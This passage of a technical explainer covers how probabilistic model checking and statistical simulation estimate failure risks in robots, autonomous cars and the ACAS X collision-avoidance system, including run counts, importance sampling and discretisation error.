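At the crossing, the first step gives bounds of 0.00005 and 0.99995, and the wide gap shows that the computation hasn't converged. Narrowing the gap to 0.0001 takes about 92,000 steps. *Sound Value Iteration* (2018) introduced a faster method that also uses the probability that the run is still undecided. After one second at the crossing, the robot has crashed with probability 0.00005 and is back in the same position with probability 0.9999. The eventual crash probability is therefore 0.00005/(1 − 0.9999), which is exactly 0.5. On an example in *Sound Value Iteration for Simple Stochastic Games* (2025), this method took one step, while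 plain two-sided bounds took 682.

Optimistic value iteration first runs ordinary value iteration, guesses an upper bound slightly above the result, and tests whether that bound is valid. If it isn't, the algorithm continues iterating and tries another guess. In experiments by Hartmanns and colleagues, ordinary and optimistic value iteration were sensible defaults, though other algorithms did better in some settings.

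When the system can loop forever, the upper bound may not converge to the true probability. Suppose the delivery robot could also choose to wait at the start, staying there with probability 1. The equation becomes x = max(x, 0.02 + 0.08x, 0.005 + 0.395x), and any x from 0.0217 to 1 satisfies it. The true probability is the smallest solution, but an upper bound that starts at 1 stays at 1. To prevent this, interval iteration first merges each group of states in which the system can remain forever and removes the choices that only keep it there.

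### Exact fractions and checkable certificates

A sound algorithm can still give a wrong answer if its implementation has a fault. *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) lists four sources of error in model checkers: programming mistakes, algorithms that nobody realises are unsound, rounding, and faults in other software the model checker relies on. Kohlen and colleagues give examples from methods meant to fix the stopping problem. The published description of sound value iteration had a small omission that affected one of 78 benchmark models, and one tool's version of interval iteration for expected costs never converged on some inputs.

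Exact arithmetic removes rounding errors. The delivery robot's maximum is exactly 1/46, which is more than 1/50, so the 2% requirement fails. In larger models, the numerators and denominators can become enormous, but Chatterjee and colleagues found that policy iteration with exact fractions was still practical. Exact policy iteration and their floating-point method each solved many problems that the other could not.

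Kohlen and colleagues verified the program itself, using a proof assistant to show that their version of interval iteration always returns valid bounds. The proof covers the low-level code, which rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up. They tested the verified code on 49 benchmark problems with between a million and a hundred million states. None reached the ten-minute time limit, and the code was about as fast as existing unverified code. The guarantee doesn't cover the rest of the tool, which still has to read and prepare the model correctly.

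Chatterjee and colleagues instead have the model checker produce a certificate, a small proof of its answer that a separate program can check. To certify an upper bound, the model checker supplies one number for each state, and the checker tests whether a single step of value iteration would raise any of them. To certify that the delivery robot never exceeds 2.2%, for instance, the checker puts x = 0.022 into the equation:

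- Corridor: 0.02 + 0.08 × 0.022 = 0.02176
- Yard: 0.005 + 0.395 × 0.022 = 0.01369

Neither result is above 0.022, so the bound is valid. Value iteration starts at 0, and no later step can take it above 0.022. Anyone can confirm this with a calculator, without relying on the program that suggested 0.022.

Lower bounds are harder to certify. If the robot can wait at the start, even a false claim that the crash probability is at least 50% passes the corresponding test, because waiting leaves the 50% unchanged. A certificate for a lower bound therefore also includes distances, which show that the actions used to justify the bound can lead to a crash.

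Chatterjee and colleagues certified 396 of 447 benchmark problems. Models with up to 100,000 states usually took less than a minute, while those with more than ten million usually exceeded the 15-minute limit. They used a proof assistant to prove their checker correct, but did not prove the step that turns a PRISM description into an MDP. Farkas certificates, an older kind, prove a single bound for the initial state, according to *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (2025). A bound for every state seems more useful for a robot, because it also bounds the risk from states the robot reaches partway through a task.

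### When there are too many states

All of these algorithms need a value for every state, so state explosion limits them all. Ten delivery robots with twenty states each have 20¹⁰ combined states, or about ten trillion. Published running times give a rough idea of what is feasible:

| Source | Model | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volk and colleagues, 2026 | Board game | 22,469 | 0.015 seconds |
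| Forejt and colleagues, 2011 | Consensus protocol | 166,016 | 3 to 11 minutes |
| Forejt and colleagues, 2011 | Wireless network protocol | 1.6 million | 1 to 3 seconds |
| Kohlen and colleagues, 2025 | 49 benchmark problems | 1 million to 100 million | Under 10 minutes each |

Some of these times, including those of Kohlen and colleagues, exclude the time spent building the model. In the 2011 results, the consensus protocol took far longer than the wireless protocol despite having about a tenth as many states, because value iteration needed more than 70,000 steps instead of 825.

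A model of the delivery robot with a hundred million states can include about 5,000 locations if it also records the battery, one door and ten learned settings. If the modeller leaves the learned settings open, it can include five million locations.

One way to handle larger models is symbolic storage. The program stores the transitions in a decision diagram, a graph that keeps repeated patterns only once, instead of listing every transition. Storm can represent the board game's 44,954 transitions with 946 nodes. Kwiatkowska and colleagues' 2025 overview describes an analysis of the Bluetooth protocol that used symbolic storage for Markov chains with more than ten billion states. This storage works well when a model is regular, as protocols with many identical parts tend to be. A map of a real building may have less repetition.

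Abstraction makes the model itself smaller. Its exact form, bisimulation, merges states that have the same labels and the same probabilities of moving to each merged group. This removed 95% of the board game's states. *Specification-Guided Path Shortcutting for Efficient Probabilistic Model Checking* (2026) explains that merging such states in a Markov chain leaves the probabilities of a broad class of properties unchanged, but that bisimulation doesn't shrink the model if no two states match. For example, the delivery robot's ten battery levels merge into one if battery level has no effect on its movements, but not if a low battery raises the corridor's crash probability from 0.02 to 0.021.

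The modeller could then give up exactness and treat the battery level as an open choice on each attempt. The model still has three states, and the worst case rises from 2.17% to 0.021/0.92, or 2.28%. This is still a valid upper bound, but it assumes that the battery is low on every trip.

Compositional reasoning avoids building the combined model. Mertens, Quatmann and Katoen (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning for Probabilistic Automata with Uncertainty*, illustrate it with a sender, a broadcast channel and a receiver, each of which can fail. Engineers establish three claims separately:

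- The sender's messages collide with probability below 0.1.
- If collisions are that rare, the channel broadcasts the message with probability at least 0.8.
- If the channel does that, the receiver gets the message with probability at least 0.7.

Engineers can then use a proof rule to conclude that the whole system delivers the message with probability at least 0.7. It is hard to find intermediate claims that are true of one component and strong enough for the next. Mertens and colleagues also show that these rules don't carry over straightforwardly to some models with uncertain probabilities, such as those whose probabilities are unknown but fixed during a run. Where the rules do apply, they suit adaptive systems because, if the receiver adapts, engineers only have to recheck the receiver's claim, provided that the sender and the channel still behave as before.

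## How many simulated runs does a claim need?

Simulation avoids state explosion because the program only has to store the current state of one run, but its result is an estimate with a margin of error. The number of runs required depends mainly on how small that margin must be and how rare the failure is, and doesn't depend on the number of states.

### Counting crashes

A simulator can't leave the delivery robot's choice of route open, so suppose the robot always takes the corridor. For each attempt, the program draws a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is below 0.90, the robot reaches the goal. If it is between 0.90 and 0.98, the robot returns to the start and tries again, and if it is higher, the robot crashes. The program checks each finished run against the property, and the estimated crash probability is the share of runs that crash. A realistic simulator replaces the single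 random number with a disturbance model that engineers build from data or expert knowledge.

Model checking put this robot's crash probability at 2.17%. A thousand simulated deliveries would include about 22 crashes on average, but chance could easily make it 13 or 31. The estimated crash probability could therefore be from 1.3% to 3.1%, so a thousand runs can't reliably show whether the robot meets its 2% limit.

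The usual formulas for the margin of error assume that the runs are independent and equally likely to fail. If an adaptive robot remembers what it learned on earlier deliveries, its deliveries meet neither condition. The engineer can fix this by counting a longer period, such as a year of deliveries, as one run and resetting the robot to factory settings, with its memory erased, before each run. The runs then estimate the probability of a crash during the first year, and each one takes much longer to simulate.

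### Choosing the number of runs in advance

Okamoto proved in 1959 that the probability of overestimating by e or more is at most exp(−2Ne²), where N is the number of runs. The same limit applies to underestimating. If the engineer accepts a total chance of error d, each direction gets half of it. Setting exp(−2Ne²) equal to d/2 and solving for N gives

N = ln(2/d) / (2e²)

For an error of at most 0.01 with 95% confidence, e is 0.01 and d is 0.05, so N is ln(40)/0.0002, or 18,445 runs after rounding up. Other choices give:

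| Largest error | Runs at 95% confidence | Runs at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 738 | 1,060 |
| 0.01 | 18,445 | 26,492 |
| 0.001 | 1,844,440 | 2,649,159 |

Reducing the error to a tenth takes a hundred times as many runs, while going from 95% to 99% confidence takes only 44% more.

The formula is conservative because it must hold for every possible probability, including 50%, where estimates vary most. Estimates vary much less for a robot that crashes on about 2% of deliveries. The Clopper–Pearson (exact binomial) interval takes advantage of this by using the number of crashes observed. At 95% confidence, its lower end is the crash probability at which at least that many crashes would occur 2.5% of the time, and its upper end is the probability at which at most that many would occur 2.5% of the time.

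If the delivery robot crashes 401 times in 18,445 runs, the exact interval is about 1.97% to 2.40%. That is roughly a fifth as wide as the interval from Okamoto's formula, which extends one percentage point either side of the estimate. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, recommend the exact method over Okamoto's formula for estimating probabilities. They calculate that it needs at most 9,701 runs for an error of 0.01 at 95% confidence, whatever the true probability. An engineer who expects a low probability can save more runs by using a small first batch to get a rough range, then calculating how many further runs are needed for the value in that range that requires the most. Each stage uses part of the allowed chance of error.

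A simpler interval found in many textbooks can be badly wrong here. It assumes that the estimate follows a bell curve and takes the curve's width from the data. The robot has a one in three chance of not crashing in 50 deliveries. When that happens, the textbook method gives an interval from 0% to 0%, which excludes the true value, so its "95%" intervals are wrong at least a third of the time. Budde and colleagues found that such problems were common in software for statistical model checking. When the user fixed the number of runs, only five of eight tools used a method with a valid guarantee by default. When the user asked for a given error instead, only two of ten did. The others often failed because they stopped as soon as their interval looked narrow enough.

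### Deciding whether the robot meets a limit

The engineer often only needs to know whether the crash probability is above or below 2%. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test can determine this with fewer runs because it stops once the evidence is strong enough.

The engineer first picks a probability on each side of the limit, say 1.5% and 2.5%. After every run, the program updates the ratio of two probabilities, that of the results so far if the crash rate were 2.5% divided by that of the same results if it were 1.5%. The ratio starts at 1. Each crash multiplies it by 0.025/0.015, or about 1.67, and each safe delivery multiplies it by 0.975/0.985, or about 0.99. For a 5% chance of error in each direction, the test rejects the robot when the ratio reaches 19 and accepts it when the ratio falls to 1/19. A robot that never crashes passes after 289 deliveries, and each crash adds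 about 50 to the number of safe deliveries needed.

If the robot always takes the yard, its crash probability is 0.83% and the test needs about 500 runs on average. If the crash probability were exactly 1.5%, the test would need about 1,100. A test with a fixed number of runs and the same chances of error would need about 2,100 in either case.

The indifference region runs from 1.5% to 2.5%, and the test may give either answer there without breaking its guarantee. The corridor robot, at 2.17%, is inside this region. The engineer could narrow the region to between 1.83% and 2.17%, which raises the average number of runs for this robot to about 8,300. That is still far fewer than the 610,000 runs Okamoto's formula requires to estimate the probability to within 0.17 percentage points. But the engineer has to choose the region before knowing how close the robot is to the limit, and a robot very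 close to the limit can always require more runs.

### Quantiles and tail risk

An average can hide bad runs. A robot might finish its deliveries with 40% of its battery left on average and still run flat too often. The 5% quantile and the conditional value-at-risk describe the bad runs directly. The 5% quantile is the battery level that the robot ends at or below in the worst 5% of deliveries. The conditional value-at-risk is the average battery level within that worst 5%, so it also reflects how far below the quantile those deliveries fall.

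In *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means* (2025), Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues added both measures to the statistical model checker MODES. They used the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which bounds the error across the whole distribution of outcomes. For all battery levels at once, the share of runs that end at or below each level is within e of the true probability. This requires the same number of runs as Okamoto's formula. With 18,445 runs, e is 0.01 at 95% confidence, so the true 5% quantile lies between the 4% and 6% quantiles of the simulated runs. The same runs give intervals for every other quantile without increasing the total chance of error.

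One of their examples is a coupon-collecting model with 17 billion states, where the quantity of interest is the number of draws:

| Measure | Estimate and interval, 100 runs | Estimate and interval, 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 13.11 (at least 10.08) | 12.90 (at least 11.82) |
| 30% quantile | 10 (9 to 11) | 10 (10 to 11) |
| Average of the lowest 30% | 8.90 (4.56 to 10.14) | 8.71 (7.28 to 9.21) |

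The average has no upper limit in the table because a very rare run could take an enormous number of draws. A similar problem affects estimates of cost. Suppose one delivery in a thousand causes $1,000 of damage and the rest cause none, so the average is $1. A sample of 500 simulated deliveries has a 61% chance of including no damage, and the textbook interval then excludes the true average. Budde and colleagues (2024) tested a model with these proportions and found that nominal 95% intervals contained the true average only about 39% of the time.

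The band is less useful for extreme quantiles. It gives information about the worst 0.1% of deliveries only if e is smaller than 0.001, which takes more than 1.8 million runs.

### When no run fails

A very safe system may pass every simulated run. This limits how high its failure probability could plausibly be, but doesn't show that it is zero.

If each run fails with probability p, the chance that N independent runs all succeed is (1 − p)^N. For 95% confidence, the engineer needs enough runs to make this at most 0.05:

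N ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3 and, when p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. To support a claim that its crash probability is below 2%, the robot needs 149 deliveries without a crash. To support a claim that its failure probability is below one in a billion, it needs three billion without a failure. At one second per run, those would take 95 years on one computer, or about five weeks on a thousand.

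The 95% means that a system with a failure probability of p or more has at most a 5% chance of passing every run. It isn't the probability that the system is safe. If the engineer plans for 3/p runs and one of them fails, the claim can no longer be made with 95% confidence. A plan that allows for one failure needs about 4.7/p runs from the start.

In *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) point out that software updates and changing surroundings can break the assumption of a constant failure probability. Strictly, the count of successful runs restarts at zero after each update, because the earlier runs tested different software. They also describe conservative Bayesian inference, which combines test results with partial prior knowledge, such as evidence about how the system was built, and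 gives the most cautious conclusion consistent with both. This can reduce the number of runs needed, but only if the prior knowledge is justified.

### Making rare failures common

Engineers usually also want to estimate how often a rare failure occurs. Direct simulation is inefficient for this because nearly every run ends without the failure. For rare failures, the useful measure of accuracy is the relative error, which is the typical error divided by the true probability. An estimate with a typical error of 0.01 is of little use if the true probability is one in a million.

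Suppose a robot crashes only when its sensor drops out and its brakes slip on the same delivery. Each fault happens independently on one delivery in a thousand, so the crash probability is one in a million. If we estimate that probability by direct simulation, the relative error is about 1 divided by the square root of the number of crashes observed. An error of 3% therefore requires about 1,100 crashes, or about 1.1 billion runs.

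Importance sampling makes dangerous events more common in the simulation, then corrects the estimate to compensate. If the simulator produces each fault on 31.6% of deliveries instead of 0.1%, both faults occur together on a tenth of deliveries, so 10,000 runs produce about 1,000 crashes. Crashes are now 100,000 times as common as at the original fault rates, so each one counts as 0.00001 of a crash. The estimate is 1,000 × 0.00001 / 10,000, or one in a million. Its relative error is √(0.9/1,000), or 3%, with about 110,000 times fewer runs than ordinary simulation would need.

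In general, the program gives each run x a weight P(x)/q(x), where P(x) is its probability under the real disturbance model and q(x) is its probability under the biased one. The estimate is

p̂ = (1/N) × (the sum of the weights of the runs that failed)

The weighted estimate is correct on average, provided the biased model can produce every failure that the real one can, a condition stated in *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (2025). The example above is the best case for a sampler that fails on a tenth of its runs, because every crash has the same weight. With uneven weights, a few heavily weighted runs can dominate the estimate, and the relative error rises.

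### A missed path to failure

A forklift can also cause a crash. On four deliveries in a million, it reverses out of a side door and hits the robot, whatever the state of the robot's sensor and brakes. This raises the true crash probability to five in a million. The engineer doesn't know that the forklift can cause crashes, so the biased simulator makes sensor and brake faults more common but leaves the forklift as rare as before.

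There is a 96% chance that the forklift never appears in 10,000 runs. If it never appears, the program reports a probability of about one in a million with a 3% relative error, which looks precise but is only a fifth of the true probability. If the forklift does appear, it will often do so in a run with neither fault. The simulator has made such runs less common, so this run has a weight of about 2, which alone raises the estimate to more than 200 in a million. The average over a huge number of such experiments would be correct, but the engineer runs only one and will most likely get a figure that is far too low.

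The 3% is calculated from the failures that occurred, so it doesn't account for a cause that never came up. Drawing some runs, say a tenth, from the real disturbance model is a partial safeguard. No failure is then more than ten times rarer in the simulator than in reality, so no weight can exceed 10. Even then, if 10,000 runs contain no forklift crash, the zero-failure rule shows only that the probability of one in the biased simulator is below about 3 in 10,000. The real probability could be up to ten times that, or 0.3%, which is 3,000 times the reported crash rate.

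*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which studies rare failures of language models, calls this problem under-coverage. It can also affect methods designed to find failures automatically. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) tested several methods on a small mathematical problem with three separate failure regions and a failure probability of about 0.35%. Two established methods gave biased estimates, and the bias tended to grow with fewer samples and rarer failures. The paper's own method, which spread its samples over all three regions, was essentially unbiased in most cases. The researchers knew that there were three regions, but an engineer testing a new robot wouldn't know how many there were.

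### Finding a useful bias

The robot with two faults was an easy case because the engineer knew what caused the crash. When the cause is unknown, the cross-entropy method can learn a biased disturbance model over several rounds. It needs a cost function, which measures how close each run came to failure, such as the smallest gap between the robot and a pedestrian. As Corso and colleagues describe it, the program simulates a batch of runs, keeps the most dangerous ones (typically between 1% and 20%), fits a new disturbance model to them, and draws the next batch from that model. From the second round on, it uses importance weights to correct for the bias introduced in earlier rounds.

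For example, suppose that wind pushes a robot sideways with a force that follows a bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The robot tips over when the force exceeds 4.75, which happens about once in a million runs. The program keeps the most dangerous tenth of each batch and moves the mean of the curve. With large batches, the rounds would go roughly like this:

| Round | Mean force in this batch | Cutoff for keeping a run | Mean for the next batch |
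|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.28 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 3.04 | 3.32 |
| 3 | 3.32 | 4.60 | 4.80 |
| 4 | 4.80 | 4.75 (failure) | 4.95 |

In the fourth round, more than a tenth of the runs fail, so the program uses the failure threshold itself as the cutoff. With the final model, more than half of the runs fail, and about 6,000 runs give a relative error of 3%. But if wind from the opposite side could also tip the robot, this model would almost never produce that wind, and the program would report half the true probability.

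Importance splitting, also called multilevel splitting, can reach rare failures without changing the model's probabilities. It breaks one rare event into a series of more common ones. An engineer might set six levels of closeness to a pedestrian, the last being a collision, so that a tenth of all runs reach the first level and a tenth of the runs at each level reach the next. When a run reaches any level before the last, the program copies its state and continues the copies with new random events. The probability of a collision is the product of the six fractions, 0.1⁶, or one in a million.

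If the copies were independent, about 60,000 runs per level, or 360,000 in all, would give a 3% relative error. But many copies share the same early history, so the program may need more runs. If a simulator can't restart from a saved state, the program can copy the disturbances from the most dangerous runs, alter them slightly at random, and simulate them from the beginning.

Corso and colleagues note that splitting copes better than the cross-entropy method when there are many disturbances, because it doesn't have to fit a formula to them. Both methods need a cost function that shows when a run is getting close to failure. If a forklift appears without any near miss first, splitting has no intermediate levels to use. In *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues replace the hard cutoffs between levels with gradual ones and use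 information about which small changes would make a run more dangerous. This can make the search more efficient, but the simulator has to supply that information.

The textbook *Algorithms for Validation* covers methods for finding failures and estimating their probability, then formal methods such as reachability analysis, which computes every state a system could enter. According to Penguin Random House, the book includes implementations of the algorithms throughout.

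No sampling method can correct a disturbance model that makes rare events too rare. *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (2025) compared two models of how drivers' acceleration varies. In simulated traffic, a bell curve significantly underestimated the crash rate, while a distribution with more extreme values gave a rate statistically indistinguishable from the real-world baseline. More runs with the bell curve would have reduced the random error in its estimate without correcting the underestimate.

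### An accelerated test of driving software

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that applied importance sampling to a complete set of driving software. The simulated traffic behaves like human drivers, including their mistakes. At each moment, the program identifies the nearby vehicle that poses the greatest risk to the car under test. It calculates each vehicle's risk by multiplying the probability of each manoeuvre the vehicle might make by the chance that the manoeuvre would cause a crash, then adding up the results. It makes the riskiest vehicle's dangerous manoeuvres more common and leaves all the others to drive normally. Importance weights then correct the crash rate for this change.

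Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, used this to test Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, on a simulated version of a test track at the University of Michigan. Without the bias, the simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, close to the 3.00 recorded in Michigan. The researchers then ran about 3,500 laps with the biased traffic, which took around 936 hours, and estimated that Autoware crashes 3.01 times per thousand miles, about 1,000 times the human rate.

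The speed-up is reported only as "orders of magnitude". An earlier version of the approach, based on reinforcement learning, was between 1,000 and 100,000 times faster than direct simulation. Autoware probably needed the speed-up less than a safer system would, because at its estimated crash rate, direct simulation would reach a 10% relative error in about 33,000 miles. For a car as safe as the average human driver, it would take about 33 million miles.

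The test also found faults that its designers hadn't anticipated. In one small roundabout, Autoware would change its path to avoid another vehicle and then get stuck, but only when the two vehicles were in particular positions. Autoware's developers fixed the problem after the researchers reported it, so the estimated crash rate applies to the version before the fix.

The crash rate leaves out crashes caused by perception errors, because the researchers gave the software the true positions of other vehicles. The program also predicted which manoeuvres would cause a crash using a model of human driving rather than Autoware itself, so it would be less effective at provoking crashes that only Autoware would have. The importance weights keep the estimate correct on average, but as with the forklift, the runs can easily miss a rare failure that the bias doesn't target.

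### Searching for the likeliest failure

Engineers sometimes need a realistic example of a failure they can fix more than they need a failure rate. In many settings it is easy to find some failure. For example, an oncoming car can always swerve at the last moment. Zhao and colleagues mention a study of large IBM systems in which more than 60% of the software faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of normal use. Fixing many such faults would hardly make a system safer.

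*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) therefore searches for the most likely sequence of events that ends in a failure. It treats the search as a Markov decision process, but here the actions are disturbances, such as a gust of wind or a pedestrian's step. A program chooses these disturbances to make the system fail. Reinforcement learning, which improves a policy by trial and error, gradually directs the search towards likely failures.

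*The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) explains how the scoring works. At each step, the program adds to its score the logarithm of the probability of the disturbance it chose, so unlikely disturbances lower the score more. A run that ends without a failure also receives a large penalty. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so among the runs that fail, the most likely one gets the best score. In one example, a car approaches a crosswalk from 35 metres away at 11.2 metres per second. The program controls the pedestrian's movements and the errors in the car's sensors, and looks for the most likely combination that leads to a collision.

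The method can also work when the simulator's internal state is hidden, as long as the program can control the simulator's random numbers. Lee and colleagues used it to test ACAS X, a system that helps pilots avoid mid-air collisions. They also developed a version that runs two systems side by side and searches for the most likely case in which one fails and the other doesn't. This version could help engineers see whether an update, or something the system has learned, has introduced a new danger.

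Adaptive stress testing doesn't by itself give a failure rate. Koren and colleagues say that the most likely failure provides a bound, since every other failure is at most as likely, but this limits only the probability of each individual sequence of events, not the total probability of failure. If the most likely sequence has a probability of one in a billion, and a million others are about as likely, the total is about one in a thousand. The search can also settle on a failure that is the most likely only among similar ones, in which case even the bound on individual sequences may be wrong.

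A search that finds no failures is also hard to interpret. The zero-failure rule doesn't apply, because the program chose the runs instead of drawing them from the disturbance model. The Stanford AI Lab says more research is needed on how confident engineers can be in this case.

Failures already found can help estimate the failure rate. Corso and colleagues describe a method that centres a biased disturbance model on the most likely known failure, then uses importance sampling to estimate the total probability of failure. This works well when all the failures lie in one compact region around that example. If there are several regions, the engineer needs an example from each.

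## What did the two methods find when applied to the same system?

Model checking avoids the sampling error of simulation, but its results usually apply to a simplified version of the system. Researchers have used both methods on an aircraft collision-avoidance system, a small drone and a robot that hands objects to people. None of these systems learns while it operates, so the comparisons cover uncertainty but not adaptation.

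### How ACAS X chooses an advisory

ACAS X tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft, called the intruder, comes dangerously close. It is the successor to TCAS, which large airliners must carry. Katz, Moss and colleagues explain in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) that TCAS uses hand-written rules. TCAS extends both flight paths in straight lines, assumes that the pilot responds after five seconds, and picks the mildest manoeuvre that leaves enough vertical distance. These rules can fail when people don't behave as assumed. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after one crew followed an air traffic controller's instruction that conflicted with their TCAS advisory.

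ACAS X instead looks up its advisories in a table that its designers computed in advance from an MDP. Each state of the MDP records the height difference between the aircraft, their climb rates, the previous advisory, and the time until the aircraft are at the same point on the map. The actions are "no advisory" and the advisories themselves, such as "climb at 1,500 feet per minute". The intruder's accelerations and the pilot's delay are random. *Analyzing the Next Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (von Essen and Giannakopoulou, 2014) examined an early version in which a pilot who isn't yet following a new advisory starts to follow it with probability 1/6 each second, or 1/5 if the advisory is more urgent.

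The designers assign a cost to each unwanted event, with a large cost for a near-collision and small ones for alerting the pilot or reversing an earlier advisory. The table then contains the expected total cost of each advisory a in each state s, with t seconds to go:

Tₜ(s, a) = c(s, a) + Σ δ(s, a)(s′) · min over a′ of Tₜ₋₁(s′, a′)

Here c(s, a) is the immediate cost, and the sum is the average cost of continuing as well as possible from the next state. The calculation starts at zero seconds, where only near-collisions have a cost, and works back to 40 seconds. This is value iteration with a fixed number of steps, so it can't stop too early.

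Suppose that a near-collision carries a penalty of 1,000 points and a new advisory carries a penalty of 10 (these numbers are invented). If the risk of a near-collision is 3% with no advisory and 1% with an instruction to climb, the expected penalty is 30 points without the instruction and 20 with it, so ACAS X issues the instruction. If the risks are 0.5% and 0.1%, the expected penalties are 5 and 11 points, so ACAS X issues no advisory. The designers accept some extra risk in the second case because pilots who hear too many unnecessary alerts may stop trusting the system.

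Because ACAS X can't measure the state exactly in flight, its tracking software produces a set of possible states with a probability for each. ACAS X then averages each advisory's costs in the table, weighted by these probabilities, and picks the advisory with the lowest average.

### One risk, three figures

Von Essen and Giannakopoulou didn't have access to the current table, so they rebuilt an earlier one from publications by MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which was developing ACAS X. They first tried existing model checkers. PRISM could load a simplified version of the model, but they gave up on the analysis after ten minutes and wrote their own program. Because time only counts down, their program had to keep only one earlier second's values in memory, which cut memory use to 2.5%.

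Each encounter begins with two aircraft 40 seconds apart and on course to come very close. A near-collision means that they are within 100 feet of each other vertically when they reach the same point on the map. The researchers computed its probability by model checking on grids of different fineness, and estimated it by simulating the original equations without a grid. The same advisory table gave these results:

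| Method | Height spacing | Climb-rate spacing | States | Near-collisions per 10,000 encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model checking, coarser grid | 50 ft | 125 ft/min | 36 million | 4.85 |
| Model checking, finer grid | 10 ft | 50 ft/min | 1.07 billion | 2.90 |
| Simulation, 38.8 million runs | No grid | No grid | No grid | 2.48 to 2.58 |

The simulation result is a 95% confidence interval with a margin of error of only about 2%, because it is based on nearly 10,000 simulated near-collisions. Sampling error therefore can't explain why the coarser grid gives almost twice the simulated risk. Most of the difference appears to be discretisation error, which comes from replacing continuous quantities with a limited set of values.

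These rates describe encounters that were already dangerous, so they are a poor guide to the risk of an ordinary flight. Most near-collisions also do no damage. Under the standard definition, which includes aircraft up to 500 feet apart horizontally, Katz and colleagues put the chance that a near-collision is an actual collision below 10%.

### How a grid creates near-collisions

When an aircraft's next height falls between two grid points, the model moves it to one of them at random, with a higher probability for the nearer point. This keeps the average height correct but adds randomness that the real aircraft doesn't have.

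For example, suppose two aircraft start 400 feet apart in height and the gap shrinks by exactly 5 feet per second. After 40 seconds the gap is 200 feet, so they always miss. On a grid with 50-foot spacing, the model can't shrink the gap by 5 feet, so each second it shrinks the gap by 50 feet with probability 0.1 and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The average gap after 40 seconds is still 200 feet, but there is a 20% chance that the gap is 100 feet or less, which counts as a near-collision. With 10-foot spacing, the chance falls to 0.1%.

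The same effect can make a model look too safe. If the aircraft were certain to end up at the same height, the extra randomness would let some of them miss. In von Essen and Giannakopoulou's tests, the estimated risk fell as the grid became finer, which suggests that coarse grids overestimated the risk for ACAS X, but they note that this isn't guaranteed. A finer height grid helped more than a finer climb-rate grid. Even a perfect grid might not have matched the simulation exactly, because the model checker also replaced the bell curve of random accelerations with a few fixed values.

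Comparisons between two advisory tables were more consistent than the probabilities themselves. The researchers computed a new table on the coarser grid, using costs they had adjusted to improve it. The new table had 14% fewer near-collisions than the original on the coarser grid, 20% fewer on the finer grid, and about 17% fewer in simulation. On the coarser grid it also matched or beat the original on every other measure, but on the finer grid it issued slightly more alerts. The researchers concluded that final comparisons of tables should rely on simulation.

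They also found that computing the table on a finer grid with the original costs made near-collisions more likely, because the optimisation used the extra detail to lower the total cost by avoiding alerts. Costs that struck an acceptable balance between safety and alerts on one grid therefore gave a different balance on another. Von Essen and Giannakopoulou suggest first setting a target for each measure, such as a maximum near-collision probability and a maximum number of alerts, and then searching for costs that meet those targets.

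### What checking every state added

The model checker gave a result for every starting state, and the worst one had a near-collision probability of 6.92 in 10,000. The likeliest near-collisions involved pilots who responded late. To find the others, the researchers computed a conditional probability:

P=? ( F near-collision | G pilot follows the advisory )

The vertical bar means "given that". If the pilot always responds at once, the probability is at most 2.30 in 100 million from any starting point. If the pilot had responded at once in all 38.8 million simulated runs, those runs would have contained at most 0.9 such near-collisions on average. The pilot model usually includes a delay, so the real number was probably much lower.

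The model checker also produced examples. In one, the pilot's aircraft starts 1,000 feet below the intruder and is climbing fast enough to pass well above it, so ACAS X issues no advisory. With 22 seconds left, the intruder begins to climb too, and the two aircraft stay close in height. Seven seconds later, ACAS X advises the pilot to descend, and a second after that to descend faster, just as the intruder's climb begins to slow. The aircraft end up 100 feet apart, which counts as a near-collision. Von Essen and Giannakopoulou found it encouraging that even the most likely cases needed such precise timing.

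Looking at a plot of the advisory table, they had also noticed a region where ACAS X gives no advisory although a near-collision is likely. When both aircraft are in level flight less than 100 feet apart in height, this region covers roughly the last 12 seconds. Silence looks like a fault, but it follows from the costs. If the risk is 40% whatever the pilot does, then with the invented costs above, silence costs 400 points and an instruction costs 410. The researchers thought silence might mislead the pilot, so they asked how often an encounter reaches such a state:

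P=? [ F ( P≥1 [ X no advisory ] ∧ P>0.1 [ F near-collision ] ) ]

The operator X means "in the next step". The formula specifies the probability of reaching a state in which ACAS X is about to give no advisory and the risk of a near-collision is above 10%. That probability was at most 0.3% from any starting state. Plain simulation is poorly suited to this question because estimating the risk would take a separate batch of simulations from each state along each run. Model checking computes the risk for all states at once.

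A third check was for split advisories, in which an alert stops and then starts again. In one example, ACAS X issues a climb advisory for two seconds, stops it, and a second later issues a descend advisory. The penalties and rewards used in the optimisation may encourage this. Reversing an advisory directly incurs a large penalty, while stopping it earns a small reward and starting a new one incurs a fairly small penalty, so the optimisation can avoid the large penalty by pausing in between.

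### Failures outside the model

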